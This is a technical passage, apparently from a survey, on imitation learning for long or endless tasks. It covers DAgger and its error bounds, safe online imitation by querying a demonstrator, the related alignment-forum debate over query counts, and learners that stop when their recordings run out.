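Kim and colleagues also lowered the reward target for expert steps from 2 to 0. With the higher target, the drone received high rewards for reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles. They compared the two versions, RAPID and the baseline, in simulated forests with a goal 60 metres ahead and 30 flights per setting. With one tree per 80 square metres, RAPID flew 64 metres on average and the baseline flew 40. With one tree per 25 square metres, RAPID averaged 40 metres and the baseline 19.

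RAPID made both changes at once, so these results don't show which helped more. The gap may also overstate RAPID's advantage over the original LS-IQ, because the baseline bootstrapped at absorbing states, while LS-IQ's published objective uses the closed-form value.

Many of the drone's demonstrations also ended before a terminal state, because Kim and colleagues sampled short avoidance manoeuvres at random. They write that the trained drone struggles far from the expert's paths, and that fixing this would require recordings that continue from such states to the end of the flight. Assigning a better value to the last recorded state wouldn't teach the drone how to recover.

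### Later comparisons

Other groups have had less success with these methods. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) tested LS-IQ and IQ-Learn in *RIZE* on four MuJoCo robots, with three and ten demonstrations and five training runs each. Their own method, which adjusts the reward targets during training instead of fixing them, beat LS-IQ on all four robots. Only IQ-Learn was competitive with it, and on the humanoid every method except theirs failed. They used the official code for both older methods, so the failure is hard to reconcile with Garg and colleagues' near-expert score from a single demonstration. Their main plots show only the best quarter of the episode scores.

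In *RILe* (2024), IQ-Learn scored 32 out of 1,000 on a walking task with the Atlas humanoid, while GAIL scored 919. On the Unitree H1 humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 12.5 and GAIL scored 965. These results fit LS-IQ's diagnosis, because walking is the kind of cyclic task in which the values lack a scale. Poor settings could also explain them, since the comparison didn't isolate the cause.

A designer can also learn the value of an ending instead of fixing it in advance. *DO-IQS* (2025) does this for tasks in which the expert decides when to stop, such as choosing when to sell a machine. It learns a gain for the "stop" action that accounts for everything afterwards, and sets the value after stopping to zero. This only works if the demonstrations contain real decisions to stop, because a recording that ends when the camera runs out of storage gives no evidence of what stopping is worth to the expert.

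### Where common code assumes an end

The imitation library doesn't support infinite-length horizons, according to its maintainers. They say that many of its algorithms, especially those that rely on reinforcement learning, don't carry over easily to endless tasks, and that much of the code for logging and calculating rewards assumes that a run will finish.

Older environments in Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, came with a wrapper that reported time limits as ordinary endings. To correct this in a standard learning algorithm, Pardo and colleagues had to remove the wrapper. They also had to change the code that estimates how much better an action was than expected, because it dropped the future value whenever the environment reset. Gymnasium's example of the error multiplies the next state's value by (1 − done) instead of (1 − terminated).

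Separate signals are now common. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for whole-body robot control whose environments return "absorbing" and "done" as different values. The library's imitation tasks can also end a run when the robot strays too far from the recorded pose. The robot may still be walking well at that point, so the designer has to decide whether straying counts as a failure or only as a convenient place to restart.

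An engineer can still use finite runs to train a robot for an endless patrol, if the code bootstraps at every time limit. But she can't tell from a score on 1,000-step runs whether the robot dives forward at step 999 or wears out at step 5,000, so she also needs to test the finished policy in much longer runs.

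## Returning to the expert, or stopping, when the demonstrations run out

A long test run may end with the patrol robot pressed against a shelf, in a state that no recording contains. The robot can't learn from practice alone what the expert would do next. The engineer can ask the expert what to do in the states the robot has reached, or program the robot to stop when it reaches them.

### Asking about the learner's own states

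The standard method for asking is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action she would take in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

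In step 2, the designer can let the expert take over at random moments, less often each round, so that a bad early policy doesn't spend its whole run in one useless place.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each screen image. Cloning didn't improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 images per round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against one. DAgger's Mario also got stuck there in early rounds, but then learned from the expert's answers how to get free.

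### Recoverable and unrecoverable mistakes

The value of DAgger depends on whether the expert could undo the learner's mistakes. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the largest extra cost of taking one wrong action and letting the expert act from then on:

u = max [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, expert's action)]

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the expert. The maximum is over all actions and all states the learner can reach. A task is recoverable if u is small.

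Let ε be the learner's error rate in the states it visits itself, averaged over H steps. To bound its extra cost, imagine a series of mixed policies. Policy k follows the learner for the first k steps and the expert for the rest, so policy 0 is the expert and policy H is the learner. Policies k and k − 1 differ only at step k. If the learner disagrees with the expert there, which happens with probability εₖ, the cost rises by at most u. Adding up the H differences gives

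J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u · Σₖ εₖ = J(expert) + uHε

Suppose a wrong turn in one warehouse leads into a loop that brings the robot back to its route after five steps, each costing 1. Then u is 5. In another warehouse, a wrong turn leads to a dead end, and u can be as large as H. With ε = 0.001, the bounds are:

| H | Extra cost, loop | Extra cost, dead end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
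| 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 (the maximum) |

The extra cost per step in the warehouse with the loop is at most 0.005 at any length, so the bound is still useful for an endless patrol if the error rate stays at 0.001. In the warehouse with the dead end, the bound is no better than the quadratic bound for cloning.

DAgger's theorems guarantee that, after enough rounds, one of its policies has an error rate close to that of the best single policy for all the states collected. That rate can still be high if no policy available to the learner can copy the expert both on the route and during recoveries. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the bounds depend on the loss achievable in the visited states. The number of rounds in the theory is also far larger than the fifteen the kart needed. With a few runs per round, it is on the order of u²H², or 25 million for the loop and 1,000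 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Even twenty laps of Super Tux Kart require about 20,000 answers from the expert. ThriftyDAgger, a method in the survey, saves effort by asking only in states that are new, where several trained policies disagree, or risky, where the robot estimates a low chance of finishing the task. Its performance is limited by how accurately it estimates novelty and risk.

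### When queries help and when they don't

Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that querying the expert can't improve on the worst-case rate of log-loss cloning if the only assumption is that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. To see why, suppose the robot starts each run in a random bay, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it starts in a bay requiring a left turn that can't be learned from the others. The chance that a thousand recordings include no run from this bay is 37%. The chance is the same if the robot makes a thousand runs of its own and questions the expert at every step, because nothing it does affects where it starts. This is consistent with DAgger's bound, which depends on the learner's error rate but doesn't specify how much data the learner needs to reach that rate.

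Queries can help if the robot can steer towards informative states. If two possible rules for the expert's behaviour differ only in an aisle she rarely visits, the robot can drive there and ask. Queries can also help if the expert says how bad each action would be, because the learner then knows which mistakes to avoid first. Sriraman and colleagues showed that they also help when the expert is noisy.

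Returning to the expert can also help learners that are too small to represent the expert's policy. Suppose the expert arbitrarily passes each pallet on the left or the right, and both sides are equally good. A network needs a lot of capacity to predict which side the expert will choose, but very little to represent the values of the two actions, which are equal. OVI, a method from *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, only has to represent the expert's values. It learns a rule for one step at a time. For each step, it runs the rules it has learned for earlier steps, asks the expert about the states it reaches, and picks a rule that no candidate value function rates much below the expert's choices.

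A robot that ignores the whims ends up in different places from the expert, so recordings alone are not enough. The paper proves that if the learner can represent only the expert's values, the data any offline method needs must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. In simulated tasks with ten rounds of queries, OVI scored higher than cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, OVI's bound on queries grows with the fifth power of the task length H, even if the total reward is capped, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. OVI also learns a separate rule for each step, so it doesn't directly cover tasks without an end.

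### One run that never restarts

DAgger relies on restarts. When the kart falls, the game puts it back in the middle of the track, but a robot that drives off a loading dock may be beyond repair. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that has a single unending run, with no resets or separate training phase. It starts with no data, and at each step either it or the demonstrator acts. The state is the whole history, so no state has to repeat, and the demonstrator's behaviour may change over time.

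The learner has a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, which may be infinite. Each hypothesis is a policy with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, the learner does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and those above it.
2. Give every action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it.
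3. Draw an action with these probabilities, and let the demonstrator act with the probability left over.

Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The learner keeps the top two, because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99 but 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. At a fork, the top hypothesis predicts a left turn with certainty, while the second predicts left with 70% probability and right with 30%. The learner turns left with 70% probability, hands over to the demonstrator with 30% probability, and never turns right by itself.

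This caution limits how much more likely an accident can become. If the true demonstrator is among the kept hypotheses, the learner never gives an action more probability than she does. Handing control to her adds a little, because she may then take the action herself. With a query probability of θ, the total is at most (1 + θ) times her own probability. If she would drive into the fire with a probability of 0.1% and θ is 30%, the total is at most 0.13%. Over many steps, these factors multiply. If the query probabilities along every possible run add up to at most 5, no event becomes more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as when she acts alone. This bound also requires the environment to react the same way whoever chose the action.

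Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that she stays among the kept hypotheses forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also bound the query probabilities. With |A| actions,

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The sum covers an endless run, so the query probability θ has to approach zero, but the learner may never stop asking. If θ were 1/√t at step t, its cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and two million times in the first trillion. As long as the true demonstrator stays among the kept hypotheses, the learner's action probabilities also converge to hers, and an event that is extremely unlikely under her control stays unlikely under the learner's.

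In a small test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The learner had 531,441 hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The formal bounds are far weaker than this result. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the query bound for the test is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a query at every step. The bound on unlikely events is weaker still. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, two actions, α = 0.001 and a run of 1,000 steps, it drops below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better rates are possible. The theorems show that safe imitation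 without resets is possible in principle, but not how many queries a real robot would need.

### The price of a long list of hypotheses

All these theorems assume that the true demonstrator is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. A designer can make the assumption more plausible with a longer list, such as every program that computes a policy in linear time. The learner is then computable, but it must compare a huge number of programs at every step. A longer list also lowers w. Since α must be smaller than w, the query bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so a list ten times as long can raise it 10,000-fold.

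michaelcohen (2021), the first author's name on the AI Alignment Forum, presented the result there in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that any such learner may need about 1/w queries. Suppose there are N hypotheses and N important decisions, and at each decision a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenter might be the true one, so the learner has to ask every time. Cohen agreed that his bound was no better than this, but considered the example far-fetched. He expected early answers to rule out about half of the competing hypotheses each time, in which case 20 answers would raise a weight of one in a million to about one half.

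Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries, for the case of two actions and deterministic hypotheses. It assumes a limit h on the total weight of dangerous hypotheses, which might predict well for a long time and then cause a disaster. The learner acts when the hypotheses supporting one action outweigh those supporting the other by more than h, or when no remaining hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise it asks the expert. This takes roughly log(1/h) + h/w queries. With h = 0.001 and w = 0.00001, that is a little over 100, compared with 100,000 for 1/w.

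Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic demonstrators but doubted that h/w is small in practice. He also pointed out that efficient methods, such as training a neural network, tend to run one hypothesis most of the time, while a learner that looks for disagreement has to run many. He estimated that this could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by h/w, which is 100 in the example.

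A learner has to assume something about the expert. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general a learner either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use similarity between states instead of a Bayesian list. Their learner asks in states unlike those it has experienced, and assumes that an answer carries over to nearby states. Its query rate and its average loss relative to the expert both approach zero as the run gets longer, even if mistakes are permanent. But for states with n dimensions, their bound on the average loss shrinks only in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the run. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes a million times as many steps for n = 2 and 10²²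 times as many for n = 10. The learner also has to know T in advance, so the run must be finite.

### Stopping when the recordings leave the action open

Asking requires an expert who is available to answer. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that can stop instead. It has full recordings of an expert in a training environment, but recordings of only the states in a test environment, where actions have different effects. For example, a company might have complete logs of an expert working in its own warehouse but only security-camera footage of the same expert at a customer's site.

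A selective policy is a pair (π, τ), where π chooses the actions and τ decides, from the run so far, whether to stop before the next action. For a small tolerance ε, it has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: in the training environment, it stops early in at most a fraction ε of runs.
- Soundness: in the test environment, its expected cost before stopping is at most ε higher than the expert's under the same stopping rule.

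Without the completeness condition, a robot that never moved would qualify. Without the soundness condition, one that never stopped would.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions. It picks one to follow and a few others as validators, then stops at the first state where any validator would act differently from the policy it is following. Suppose the expert turned left at every fork in training, and every fork had a blue sign. "Always turn left" and "turn left at blue signs and right at others" both fit the recordings. If the robot follows one and uses the other as a validator, it stops at the customer's first red sign. The state-only recordings show which disagreements come up in the test environment, so a few validators are enough.

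For a million deterministic candidates and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 39,000 full recordings to keep early stops in training below 10%, and about 520,000 additional state-only recordings to keep the extra cost in the test environment below 10% of the maximum. Neither number depends on H if the candidates use one rule for all steps. But the theorem doesn't limit how often the robot stops at the customer's site. If every run there contains something new, the robot may stop every time.

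Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in which the expert takes over when the learner stops. The learner had 30 full recordings from each training environment. In the table, an unnecessary handover is one in the training environment, and the gap is the difference in score between the expert and the learner acting alone in the test environment.

| Task | Change in the test environment | Unnecessary handovers | Share of the gap closed |
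|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| BipedalWalker | 40% of the motor torque | 1.6% | 51% |

At these rates, a robot would call for help needlessly once in every 16 to 63 runs. Choosing the validators carefully clearly mattered only on Pendulum. On the other tasks, a random group of validators did about as well, and so did a rule that stopped when too many of the trained policies disagreed.

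Stopping helped least when the learner got into trouble in states that resembled the demonstrations. After a single shove at the start of a run, the walker's later states resembled those in the recordings, and the method closed none of the gap. In one version of Space Invaders, the handover came so late that the score was lower than if the learner had continued alone.

If nobody takes over, stopping protects some goals but sacrifices others. A parked patrol robot will never enter the fire, which satisfies the safety goal, but it will also never return to its charger, which violates the liveness goal. The soundness condition does not cover anything after the stop, which may be acceptable for a car that can pull over but not for a drone in mid-air.

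### Consequences that the expert has never seen

Suppose an expert has driven the patrol robot for six months, taking every corner at full speed. She wants the robot to keep patrolling forever, but she doesn't know that this cornering is wearing out a wheel bearing, which will fail in the second year.

DAgger can't correct the expert's mistake, because it measures the learner's error against her answers. She will answer "full speed" for every queried corner, so a policy that slows down counts as wrong. A policy that copies her perfectly will break the bearing, just as she would. More rounds of queries only make the policy match her more closely.

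Cohen and colleagues' learner has no final step, but its theorems give protection only against events that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. It asks her only when its hypotheses disagree about what she would do, so if they all predict full speed, it doesn't ask, however uncertain the effect on the bearing is. It has one advantage over a fixed set of recordings. If she would notice the vibration in the second year and slow down, the true hypothesis includes that change. As long as the learner has kept that hypothesis, it will then hand over to her instead of taking corners at full speed by itself.

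If every corner looks like the recorded ones, a selective policy won't stop while the bearing wears out. If the state includes a vibration sensor, the validators may disagree once the readings become unusual, and the robot may stop before the wheel comes off, though too late to save the bearing. The formal guarantee doesn't cover the second year, because it requires expert recordings as long as the robot's own run.

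Both approaches are more likely to work when the robot can still avoid the damage once the warning signs appear. In the earlier example, the motor overheats after forty minutes, but the expert has never walked the robot for more than ten. With a temperature sensor, the robot can recognise a hot motor as unfamiliar and stop to let it cool. It can also ask the expert, who could probably work out that the robot should slow down despite never having seen a hot motor. The bearing gives no warning in time, so someone has to learn about the problem another way, such as by running a wheel on a test rig until it fails.
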